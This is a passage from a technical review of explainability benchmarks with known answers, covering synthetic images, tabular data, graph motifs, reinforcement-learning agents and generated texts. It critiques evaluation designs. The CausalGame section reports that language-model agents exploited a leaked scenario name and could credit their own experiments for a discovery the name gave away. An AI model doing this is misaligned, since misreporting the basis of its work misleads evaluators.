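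They scored each map mainly by its *earth mover's distance* from the reference, which measures how far one would have to move the attribution, like a pile of earth, to match the reference. Attribution just outside a shape therefore worsens the score less than attribution on the far side of the picture. They tested sixteen methods on three types of model, all more than 80% accurate, and compared them with four baselines: random scores, the picture itself and two edge detectors.

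Many methods did not do significantly better than these baselines. Smoothed noise lowered the scores in most cases, as one would expect if the methods highlight suppressors. With that background, one of the edge detectors (a Laplace filter) beat nearly every method on the moving shapes and on XOR, even though it does not use the network at all. The filter has an advantage there because a smooth background contains few sharp edges apart from those of the shapes.

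These results show that the maps don't reliably identify which pixels carry information about the class. The maps may still be describing the network accurately, since it may well use background pixels to cancel noise. Networks with similar accuracy also produced very different maps, perhaps because they used different pixels.

### Birds with removable parts

The birds described in the previous section avoid this problem, because their reference comes from the network's own responses. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four pairs of feet, nine tails and six pairs of wings. These parts allow 2,592 combinations, and 50 chosen at random became species. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, and a human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly. When a training picture lacks some parts, every species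 that has all the remaining parts counts as a correct answer.

Hesse and colleagues score three qualities:

- *Completeness*: whether the explanation finds the parts that matter without also including irrelevant ones. One check keeps only the highlighted parts and tests whether the prediction stays the same.
- *Correctness*: whether the parts' scores have the same order as the drops in output when the program removes each part in turn.
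- *Contrastivity*: whether the explanation changes appropriately when the user asks about a different species.

The tests covered 24 combinations of network and method. BagNet, a network that examines small patches separately and adds up the evidence, had the highest overall score. This makes sense because an attribution map describes separate contributions, and BagNet works that way. Among the methods that apply to any network, integrated gradients did best on average. LIME's explanations were about as complete but were poor at showing how much each part mattered.

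Every method was weak on correctness. The methods tended to find the important regions but could not reliably rank them by importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest a second possible reason for this, that one number per part may be too simple a description of the network. Their reference has the same limitation because it removes only one part at a time.

The generated pictures also come with exact outlines of every part, so researchers can check explanations that aren't maps. ProtoPNet, for example, explains a prediction by pairing a patch of the picture with a similar-looking patch from the training data. Of 1,000 such pairs, only 510 shared a bird part, and 26.3% of the patches from the test pictures touched no part of the bird.

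### Testing the usual metrics

A known answer can also show which of the usual substitutes deserve trust. In May 2026, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used one to compare metrics for *class activation maps*. Such a map is a weighted sum of the activation patterns $A^k$ in one layer of an image network,

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big),$$

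where the weight $w_k^c$ reflects how much pattern $k$ matters for class $c$. Grad-CAM, the best-known version, takes the weights from gradients. Maps from the deeper layers can be as coarse as 7 by 7 cells.

Their pictures show one of six shapes (a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty) over a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and some are very small. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test pictures use new ones. The networks were about 99% accurate, so they can't have depended much on the background. This accuracy doesn't establish which part of a shape the networks used, a problem that Zhang and colleagues raised about squares.

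Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten explanation methods on four networks and measured how closely each map matched the outline of the shape. They then calculated several metrics that don't require a known answer and checked which agreed with this result. They repeated the comparison with FunnyBirds.

*Average Drop*, a widely used metric, agreed least with the known answer on both datasets. It multiplies the picture by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls, so a map that highlights everything removes nothing and gets a perfect score. An existing composite metric that penalises large maps also gave a good score to a map set to half strength almost everywhere. ROAD did much better. It compares the damage from disturbing the most important pixels first with the damage from disturbing the least important ones first. The paper's own metric, ARCC, combines ROAD with measures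 of compactness and stability. It agreed best with the known answer for the shapes and about as well as ROAD for the birds.

They then used ARCC to evaluate RefineCAM, their method for sharpening maps, on 1,000 ordinary photographs. RefineCAM raised the score of one Grad-CAM variant from 0.37 to 0.51 on one network but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on another. The same team designed the dataset, the metric and the method, so this is weaker evidence for RefineCAM than an independent test would be.

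### Tables with correlated columns

With tabular data, an experimenter can adjust how strongly the columns depend on each other. In XAI-Bench, Liu and colleagues draw the features from a normal distribution in which every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The target is a sum of functions of the individual features, such as weighted values, steps or cosines. The table below shows their results for a neural network at $\rho = 0.5$. SHAPR is a version of KernelSHAP that estimates how the features depend on each other. MAPLE combines local linear models with similar training examples, and breakDown adds features greedily by their effect on the output.

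| Measure | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | breakDown | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true Shapley values | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Remove and retrain (ROAR) | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Monotonicity | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.126 | 0.114 |

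Monotonicity tests whether features with higher scores have larger effects on the output as the experimenter adds the features one by one. Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores imply with the actual change after noise is added to the features.

SHAPR leads on three measures, breakDown on one and MAPLE on one. Monotonicity hardly separates any method from random scores. SHAPR's lead on the true Shapley values is partly by definition, because the reference values are conditional Shapley values, which SHAPR is designed to estimate.

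The disagreement was greater on a simulated version of a wine-quality dataset, with 11 features whose correlations match those in the real data. SHAPR had a correlation of 0.95 with the true Shapley values, but its ROAR score was 0.55, below the 0.70 for random scores. MAPLE had the best ROAR score, at 0.82, but a faithfulness of only 0.03.

Stronger correlation between the features generally lowered faithfulness. With a linear target and independent features, most methods scored above 0.9. When the features were almost perfectly correlated ($\rho = 0.99$), LIME lost as much as 90% of its score.

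### A benchmark from the makers of a competing method

XAI-Bench computes exact Shapley values, which limits it to small tables. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, October 2026) uses a much larger benchmark, with random causal graphs of 100 to 1,000 features. It also introduces a new version of integrated gradients that uses a causal graph to assign credit. The method works out how much of each feature's change from the baseline to the input came from its causes, and gives that part of the credit to those causes.

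To illustrate the difference, suppose the model is $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and the two are always equal. Both features average 0 and equal 1 in the case being explained. The last row gives the reference that Michiels and colleagues use, which is the effect on the output of setting a feature to its actual value instead of the baseline and letting everything downstream adjust.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
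|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 2 | 0 |
| Reference: effect of the intervention | 2 | 1 |

In the benchmark, each feature with causes depends on them through a weighted sum, a flattened curve or a product, plus noise. The target is a weighted sum of a randomly chosen fifth of the features, and the model is a Lasso. Michiels and colleagues compared the order of the scores with the order of the true effects for 100 cases in each of five runs. For features without causes, the new method's correlation was close to 1. The correlation was slightly lower for causal Shapley values and far lower for conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients. The new method also had the highest correlation when they included all features.

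It matters that the inventors of the winning method designed this test, because several of their choices suit it:

- The reference rewards upstream causes, which is what the method is for. Ordinary integrated gradients loses for describing the model's function, and in the example above it describes that function correctly.
- The main result covers only features without causes, where the new method concentrates its attribution.
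- Comparing only the order hides errors in size. In the example, the method gives $x_2$ a score of 0 when its effect is 1, yet the order is right.
- Both causal methods received the true equations, which nobody has in practice.
- Causal Shapley values had to rely on sampling, with 10 random orderings of the features. From 464 features upwards, Michiels and colleagues cut this to 4 because the runs took too long.

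These choices don't make the result wrong, and Michiels and colleagues disclose all of them. They also state that their method is unsuitable for debugging a model. When they repeated the test with equations learned from the data, the scores hardly changed. Their method is also faster than causal Shapley values, which become impractical with so many features. But the designers of a test make dozens of small decisions while knowing which method they hope will win, so the benchmark is good evidence that the method does what its inventors intended, but weaker evidence that it beats its rivals at a task someone else would have chosen.

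### Planted patterns in graph neural networks

A *graph neural network* takes a set of nodes and links as its input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. This graph is the input data, not a causal graph. Each layer updates every node with information from its neighbours, so after three layers a node's value can depend on nodes up to three links away. An explanation usually picks out the links or nodes that mattered for a prediction.

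The standard tests plant a small pattern, or *motif*, in a larger graph. In BA-Shapes, the program starts with 300 nodes, attaches 80 "houses" at random places and adds some random links. A house has five nodes and six links, which form a square with a triangular roof. The neural network has to classify each node as the top of a house, a shoulder, a bottom corner or not in a house. The reference explanation for any node in a house is the whole house.

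In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) showed that a network may not need the whole house to classify a node correctly. They gave a trained network only parts of the graph and measured the entropy of its prediction, which is lower when the network is more certain. For a shoulder node, either the triangle or the square alone led to the correct answer with about the same certainty as the house. A method that returned the triangle would have found a smaller sufficient explanation, but its recall would be 0.5 because the triangle has three of the house's six links.

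Trivial explanations also scored about as well as the house. For top nodes, the average entropy was 1.21 with the house and 1.25 with only the node itself, so the rest of the house added almost nothing. For shoulder nodes, returning all the input available to the network gave a slightly lower entropy than the house (0.93 against 0.96).

The usual score, AUROC, adds to the problem because it can be high even when the highest-ranked links are all wrong. If six links out of 1,000 are correct and a method ranks six wrong links above them, the AUROC is still 0.994, because the correct links outrank the other 988. The area under the precision–recall curve is stricter, since it depends on how many of the highest-ranked links are correct. Himmelhuber and colleagues calculated both scores for GNNExplainer, a popular method that learns a score for each link. The last row comes from a similar dataset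 with rings of six nodes attached to a tree.

| Node | AUROC | Area under precision–recall curve | Recall with 6 links | Recall with 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Shoulder | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom corner | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Ring | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Experimenters commonly keep six links because they know the motif has six, which gives the method information that no user would have about a real graph. The selected links may also be insufficient to reproduce the network's prediction. When Himmelhuber and colleagues gave the network only the six links that GNNExplainer selected, its prediction changed for 66% of the top nodes. They recommend searching for the smallest motif that the trained network needs and using that as the reference.

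Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, tried to prevent such faults in the data instead. Building on earlier criticism by Faber and colleagues, they list three: several explanations may be equally valid, the network may be too weak to have learned the intended one, and a trivial explanation may score well. Their generator, ShapeGGen, creates about 1,200 small clusters, plants a motif in each and links the clusters together. The network must count the motifs that touch a node's immediate neighbourhood (one or two in the basic version), so the node's own place in a motif no longer gives the answer. If several explanations are valid, the explanation method gets the score for the one it matches best.

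This leaves some ambiguity, because a network could still recognise a house by its roof alone. The nodes also carry numerical features, and the generator is designed to make some of them informative about the label, so a network could rely on those features and make little use of the motifs.

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight methods and found that SubgraphX, which searches for whole connected pieces of the graph, was the most accurate on average. They also kept only the parts that each method ranked in the top quarter and measured how far the prediction shifted, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1. The average shift was 0.75 when the motifs were houses and about 60% lower when they were triangles. Some of this gap may arise because larger motifs fit less easily within the top quarter. For explanations in terms of node features, the best method beat random scores by only 0.001.

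Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* that many comparisons of this kind used a single type of graph network. The type of network may affect the explanations as much as the method does, so their study covers twelve explanation methods, eight types of network and six datasets.

### Patterns across the benchmarks

Explanations get worse when more parts of the input could plausibly account for the output. This happened with extra objects in SMERF, smoothed noise in XAI-TRIS, correlated columns in XAI-Bench and larger motifs in ShapeGGen. Different teams found this using different kinds of data and different references, so a fault in any one design is unlikely to be the cause. It is also a concern for practical use, because real photographs and tables contain many related features.

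Average scores also hide failures in several of the benchmarks. Most methods passed SMERF's simple rules on average but failed on particular groups of pictures, and GNNExplainer's results depended on a node's position in the house motif. A user looks at one explanation at a time and can't tell whether it comes from a group where the method fails.

The ranking of the methods changes from one benchmark to another. Guided backpropagation was among the worst in SMERF but among the better methods in ShapeGGen. Integrated gradients was one of the strongest in SMERF and the best general-purpose method in FunnyBirds, but did poorly on the random causal graphs of Michiels and colleagues. It did poorly there because they scored explanations against causes in the world, while SMERF and FunnyBirds scored them against what the network relied on. This difference can't explain all the reversals. In FunnyBirds,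 the order of the methods changed from one network to another with the same pictures and scoring, and in XAI-Bench it changed from one measure to another with the same data and model.

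## Explaining agents in worlds that can be altered

An agent acts on its surroundings, and each action changes what it observes next, whereas the classifiers in these benchmarks only give an output for each input. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions from its observations. In *reinforcement learning*, the usual way of training such agents, the policy is a neural network that learns from rewards.

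Explaining what an agent did involves both the world's dynamics and the agent's policy. The experimenter wrote the dynamics and so knows exactly how the current state and the agent's action produce the next state. The policy is learned in training, so a generated world provides no ground truth for checking explanations of it.

Suppose an agent enters the room with the lever and the lamp. The key is now always in place, and the agent can pull the lever any number of times before trying the door. Each pull reverses the lever and immediately switches the lamp, which still matches the lever in 90% of rooms and shows the opposite in the rest. One agent pulls the lever whenever it is down, while another pulls it whenever the lamp is dark, regardless of the lever's position.

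| Lever at start | Lamp | Agent that reads the lever | Agent that reads the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Dark (matches) | Pulls; door opens | Pulls; door opens |
| Up | Lit (matches) | Leaves it; door opens | Leaves it; door opens |
| Down | Lit (reversed) | Pulls; door opens | Leaves it; door stays shut |
| Up | Dark (reversed) | Leaves it; door opens | Pulls; door stays shut |

In the last row, the agent that reads the lamp spoils a room that was already in order. The full explanation is that the dark lamp causes the agent to pull, the pull lowers the lever, and the lowered lever shuts the door. The experimenter knows the last two links in this chain because they are part of the world. The first link is part of the policy, so finding it requires an experiment on the agent, such as setting the lamp by hand and watching whether the agent pulls.

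Records of an agent's behaviour can also hide causes. In every room, the lever is up by the time the first agent tries the door, so the lever's final position has no association with anything, even though the door depends on it. The second agent always finishes with a lit lamp, so the one thing it looks at never varies across its final states.

### Testing what people read into saliency maps

Researchers have often used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents, and have drawn detailed conclusions from them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, from 11 of the papers, that used such maps as evidence. All 46 treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus of attention. Forty also proposed how the agent used that area, for example that a racing agent recognised dawn from the colours of the sky and was preparing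 for the next race. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test. According to one, an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could refute that.

Atrey and colleagues made claims based on saliency maps testable by putting them in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in certain behaviour. They then altered the game and checked whether the saliency map changed as the claim implied. A saliency method itself intervenes on the input, for instance by blurring pixels, which can produce images that the game never would. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's underlying state, using the rebuilt Atari games in Toybox. They could move an enemy or a row of bricks, and the game drew the new screen by its usual rules.

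Three kinds of saliency map were drawn for agents trained on two games. Jacobian maps use gradients, perturbation maps blur small regions, and object maps mask whole objects.

The first game was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, trained agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball into it, and the maps highlight the area around a tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the bricks moved sideways, but it weakened when they moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and the paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

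This result counts against the general claim, but the agent may still aim at tunnels in the place where it usually makes them. Atrey and colleagues compared only the maps and did not test whether the agent steered the ball into the displaced tunnel, so the result doesn't show whether the agent's policy is narrow or the map is unreliable.

The second experiment used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The score doesn't affect the enemies or the maze, but Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that plays the same way every time could use the score as a clock to choose its next move. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, with 50 samples for each. Every alteration changed the reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the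 score stayed much the same.

The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, both relative to normal play. The paper gives no Jacobian figure for the first row.

| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Jacobian maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Set to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
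| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

For object maps, the four correlations range from 0.041 to 0.274. Even at the highest, changes in saliency account for less than 8% of the variation in the changes in reward. The paper's main text reports only one of the four as statistically significant, while its appendix reports three. This discrepancy matters little here, because with this much data a correlation can be significant but too weak to be useful.

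The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the displayed score. A reference explanation based on the game's rules would have marked the score as irrelevant, so this finding would have counted as an error. But the maps couldn't show how the agent used the score, since they looked similar whether it played well or badly.

The third experiment tested the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, which would suggest that the agent monitors nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency in the object maps ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies by hand, the correlations stayed between −0.06 and 0.04.

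The perturbation maps better illustrate why the intervention was needed. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and salience from −0.19 to −0.32. Under intervention, the correlation was significant for only one enemy, at −0.13, although the samples for the other four were smaller. Another variable that changes with distance, such as the player's position in the maze, may have produced most of the original correlation.

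Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, useful for suggesting hypotheses that then need testing. Their evidence comes from two games and one type of agent. They add that repeated interventions would work poorly on agents with memory, because earlier alterations could affect later behaviour.

### Causal graphs as explanations

A saliency map describes one moment, but the purpose of an action is often to make something else possible later. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people to explain agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Most of the 240 explanations referred to a future action that depended on the current one. The researchers therefore based their own explanations on *opportunity chains*, in which one event enables a second and the second causes a third.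 For example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and the ice causes a fall the next day.

They extract these chains from an *action influence model*, a causal graph whose arrows depend on which action the agent takes. In a study with 90 people, their explanations did better than two alternatives, judged by how well people predicted the agent's next action and how satisfied they were. These measures don't show whether the explanations matched a known answer. The graphs were also made by hand. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, object that this required experts and that the approach works only with a limited set of actions.

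Yu and colleagues learn the graph from records of play. Let $u_i$ be a variable in the current state or action, $v_j$ a variable in the next state, and $u_{-i}$ all the current variables except $u_i$. The program draws an arrow when $u_i$ still carries information about $v_j$ after it has taken everything else into account:

$$u_i \to v_j \iff u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}.$$

A neural network then estimates how much each arrow matters under a given action, and the program follows the strong arrows forward from the action to the rewards. In one StarCraft task, the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible. The program's explanation for building supply depots is that depots allow the agent to build barracks, barracks produce marines, and the number of marines rises from 0 to 6 four steps later.

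To check such chains, Yu and colleagues wrote a small world with known dependencies. It has five state variables ($x_1$ to $x_4$ and a clock) and four possible actions. What affects $x_3$ depends on the action $a$:

$$x_3' = x_3 + \text{noise} + \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } a=0\\ x_2 & \text{if } a=1\\ 5 & \text{if } a=2\\ 10 & \text{if } a=3.\end{cases}$$

Both $x_1$ and the clock tend to grow over time, so they are strongly correlated although neither causes the other. The full method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. Learning a separate graph for each action gave 97.0%, and using the neural network's weights without first finding a graph gave 90.0%.

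Five variables at one step, five at the next and four actions allow 100 possible arrows, of which 26 exist. If the accuracy counts all 100, a program that reported no arrows would score 74%. Against that baseline, the 90% scored by the neural network alone would be much less impressive, though the full method would still do very well. The test uses a single small world, however, and its designers also designed the method.

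The test also scores only the account of the world's dynamics. In the StarCraft task, the version without a graph gave the game clock a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots. Yu and colleagues rightly call this a mistake, because the passage of time doesn't cause depots to be built. They trace it to the agent's habit of building more depots as the game goes on. But a policy with that habit might well use the clock to decide when to build, and their test can't detect this. They argue that their explanations are closer to the agent's intentions because the agent learns from the same causal model that explains it. But the policy may not follow the causal relations in that model, just as a classifier can learn a shortcut from data generated from a known graph.

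The agent's habits also affect which parts of the world the program can discover. In StarCraft, more workers bring in more money, but the learned graph had no arrow from workers to money. Yu and colleagues suggest that the agent had not experimented enough with building workers. A similar problem arises with the agent that always leaves the lever up, because its records don't show what the lever does.

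Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, draw graphs of broader strategic features, such as how many units of each type each side has in a strategy game. For each pair of features, a statistical model estimates how much a change in one would alter the other, with the remaining features held fixed. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates fall on the same side of zero. *CausalXRL* describes the resulting graphs as substitutes for the policy that match its behaviour but are not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

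Zhang and colleagues had no known graph of the policy, so they scored the explanations on their accuracy in predicting the agent's actions. Accuracy was between 86.0% and 91.4% in four games. An ordinary decision tree did better in the simplest game (94.1% against 91.4%) and worse in the other three. The test included only situations in which the graph contained a cause for the action, which may have made the task easier.

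Prediction is a weak test of an explanation, because an explanation can predict well and still be wrong about the cause. In the room, the claim that the second agent pulls the lever when the lever is down predicts its first move 90% of the time, although the agent never looks at the lever. In a small study, eight experienced players of strategy games correctly predicted what would happen next in 8 of 8 cases with the causal graph, and in 4 of 8 with SHAP scores and earlier game states. That suggests the graphs help people anticipate play, which is a different goal from finding out what drives the policy.

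### Policies with a known structure

An experimenter can also write the policy by hand, as others do with a network's weights. Many robots already run on *behaviour trees*, which people design. A signal enters at the top of the tree and passes from left to right through nodes that check conditions or carry out actions. A "sequence" node stops when one of its branches fails, while a "fallback" node tries its branches until one succeeds.

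Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, combine the behaviour tree with a causal model of the world. Their program explains decisions such as why a robot ended a memory exercise instead of repeating the sequence. It tries changing each earlier variable and returns the changes that would have led to the other decision. For example, the explanation might be that the user's frustration was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence if it had been 0.7 or lower. One can then ask why frustration was so high and trace the causes back through earlier steps.

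They score the explanations with a measure called *target recovery*:

1. Run the tree from a default starting state and record what it does.
2. Change one variable in the starting state and run it again.
3. Find the first point at which the behaviour differs, and ask for an explanation of the difference.
4. Count a success if the changed variable is among the reasons given.

Love and colleagues generated 450 random combinations of a tree and a world, with two to eight end nodes and four to twelve yes/no variables. Of 1,800 comparisons, 1,113 showed no difference in behaviour and so could not be scored. In the other 687, the program recovered the changed variable every time.

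This perfect score follows almost directly from the design. The program has access to the tree and the world's equations, both of which are deterministic, and it tries each change on its own before trying combinations. One of those changes restores the default value of the altered variable, which by construction restores the default behaviour. The test confirms that the software works, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover the causes of an unknown policy.

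Target recovery also doesn't penalize extra answers, so a method that listed every variable would score 100%. Love and colleagues' program returns only changes that would have produced the other decision, but it still gave 3.7 explanations on average and as many as 14. In a larger simulation of the memory exercise, with 26 variables, it gave 9.7 on average and as many as 37. A user would need another rule to choose among them.

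The measure is more demanding for methods that don't search the model exhaustively. Love and colleagues gave two language models a description of the tree, the world and the recorded events in the memory exercise. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, recovered the changed variable in 6% or 20% of runs, depending on the prompt. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters did so in 45% or 53%. Both models are small enough to run on a single computer, so these scores are weak evidence of what leading models can do. Having all the relevant facts in the prompt was still not enough for these two to recover the variable reliably.

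### Which obstacles caused the crash

One event can have several correct explanations, even when the experimenter has complete control of the world. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated cars that a neural network steers around obstacles. An engineer who wants to reproduce a crash needs a *sufficient explanation*, a set of obstacles that causes the same crash on an otherwise empty track. To prevent the crash, the engineer needs a *necessary explanation*, a set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. In both cases, the set must contain no superfluous obstacles.

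In the example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two alone would not cause it. A test that removes one obstacle at a time would therefore give 1 and 3 no importance. The same problem arises when the lever and the lamp can substitute for each other.

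The sets {3, 5, 6} and {1, 3} correctly answer different questions, but their intersection over union is 0.25, so a method that returned one would fail a benchmark that used the other as its reference. When several sets of the same kind are valid, the benchmark should score a method's answer against the closest one, as ShapeGGen does.

Yaacov and colleagues generated 100 crash scenes for each of 15 track designs in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles in each scene. With 19 obstacles there are more than 500,000 possible sets, and testing each set requires running the simulation again. Their search first removes random groups of obstacles to estimate each obstacle's *degree of responsibility*, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 in the example each have a responsibility of ½. The search then tries the obstacles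 with the highest estimates first. In every setting, this took fewer simulation runs than trying sets in order of size, though the reduction varied. On one type of track with 19 obstacles, it took 2,305 runs instead of 3,169.

They also used the necessary explanations to find small changes to a scene that would avoid the failure. In almost every setting, with a limit of 400 runs, these changes were closer to the original scene than those found by two other methods.

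Rerunning the simulation is a strong check because every run uses the car's own controller, so nobody has to guess what it learned. But the result depends on both the controller and the world. It identifies obstacles that made a difference without showing whether the network misjudged a distance, the car steered too late or there was no way through. The basic definition also counts any different outcome as a change, even if the car avoids obstacle 6 and hits another one.

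### Reports about the world and reports about the agent

When an agent writes its own explanation, it is especially easy to confuse the world with the policy. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks language-model agents to design drones that survive missions. A hidden structural causal model determines which drones return. The agent distributes protection over seven components, such as the engine, wings and antenna, and may test 200 drones in up to ten batches. It then submits a final design, which the program tests on 1,000 drones, and a report explaining the design.

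In one family of scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to come back. An agent that sees that the surviving drones tend to have damaged antennas might wrongly conclude that the antenna needs more protection.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate of the 30 models across 14 scenarios, at 68.0%, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. Only 5% to 7% of sessions received any credit for causal reasoning in the report. Three language models graded the reports, and they agreed only moderately on causal reasoning. Stronger models are now available, so these figures don't show the current limit.

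The grades compare each report with the hidden model of the world, not with what led the agent to its design. A report can describe either one accurately without describing the other. Suppose an agent tries several designs, picks the one with the most survivors and reports exactly that. Its report accurately describes the choice but earns no credit for explaining the mechanism.

The opposite case could have arisen from a leak that Chen and colleagues discovered in early runs. The simulator's interface showed the scenario's name, and some names revealed the trap. Thirteen models repeated the leaked name in 20% to 62% of their reports. An agent that learned about the trap from the name could describe the world correctly but wrongly credit its experiments for the discovery. After Chen and colleagues hid the names, survival was 18.5 percentage points lower on average than in the runs with the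 leak, which is good evidence that the names had influenced the designs.

When the agents received balanced records instead of records of surviving drones only, their survival rate rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. The biased records had evidently misled many of them, whatever they reported. An experimenter could test an individual agent's account of itself by making the same kind of change to the evidence the agent cites and checking whether its design changes.

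### The choice of generator affects the agent

The generator also affects what kind of policy the agent learns. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied agents that play CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels. They trained agents on different numbers of levels and found that the learned features became easier to interpret as the number increased. They propose, as an unproven hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to develop when the training examples are diverse enough to require them. An agent trained on few levels can memorise what to do in each one, but with many levels it has to recognise things that recur, such as obstacles and enemies.

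The number of generated levels an agent trains on may change an explanation method's score even if the method stays the same. A method that describes behaviour in terms of enemies and obstacles may fail on an agent trained on few levels because that agent has no such concepts. The Amidar agent, which played a deterministic game, may have been an example. Varying the maze and the starting game score would have made the game score much less useful for tracking time. Experimenters should therefore test a method on agents trained with different numbers of levels, and check how each agent plays on levels it has not seen. Alchemy allows this kind of check because its chemistry changes, and CausalWorld does because it has separate ranges for training and testing.

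As with the classifiers, the generator has to vary the lamp and the lever separately, at least in the test, because adding more levels does not help if the lamp matches the lever in all of them.

A very diverse generator could make an explanation method look better than it would in practice. Agents trained with it may learn tidy, recognisable features, while agents in practical use may have trained on narrow data and may rely on memorised cues. Even features that are easy to name can lead to a wrong explanation of a particular action. Testing a method on agents from both narrow and diverse generators would show how much it depends on agents having learned concepts that people recognise.

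## Explaining language models with generated texts and planted preferences

An experimenter can change one object in a game or one number in a table, but a concept in a text may be spread over many sentences. A job applicant's education, for example, can show in the duties they describe as well as in their degree. Tests of language models therefore often score concept effects, such as the effect of the applicant's gender on the model's verdict. To measure such an effect, the experimenter needs a second version of the text, as it would have read if the concept had been different.

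*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates such pairs of texts from structural causal models. The benchmark has three tasks, and its texts average a little over 300 words.

| Task | Text | The tested model predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | A job applicant's personal statement | The applicant's quality, on three levels | 998 |
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with the personnel department | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |
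| Disease detection | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |

In the first two tasks, the concepts in the text cause the label. In the third, the disease causes the symptoms the patient describes.

### One applicant, two statements

The CV task has eight concepts, including gender ($G$), race ($R$), age ($A$), education ($E$), work experience ($W$), volunteering ($V$) and certificates ($C$). Four of the equations are

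$$E = [0.4(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E], \qquad W = [0.5A + 0.3E + \varepsilon_W],$$

$$C = [0.15(E + W) + \varepsilon_C], \qquad Q = [0.3(E + V + C + W) + \varepsilon_Q],$$

where $Q$ is the applicant's quality and the brackets mean rounding to the nearest permitted level. Toker and colleagues took some inspiration from US labour statistics, but they don't claim that the equations describe real hiring.

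Suppose the program draws a Black woman in the middle age group ($R = 0$, $G = 0$, $A = 1$) who does not volunteer, with noise terms of 0.75, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. An intervention then sets gender to male ($G = 1$) and keeps the noise terms the same.

| Concept | Original | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 1.15, rounded to 1 (bachelor's) | 1.55, rounded to 2 (master's) |
| Work experience | 0.9, rounded to 1 (6–10 years) | 1.2, rounded to 1 (6–10 years) |
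| Certificates | 0.4, rounded to 0 (none) | 0.55, rounded to 1 (has one) |
| Quality | 1.0, so 1 (potential hire) | 1.6, rounded to 2 (recommended) |

Gender has no arrow to quality in this graph and affects it only through education and what follows from education.

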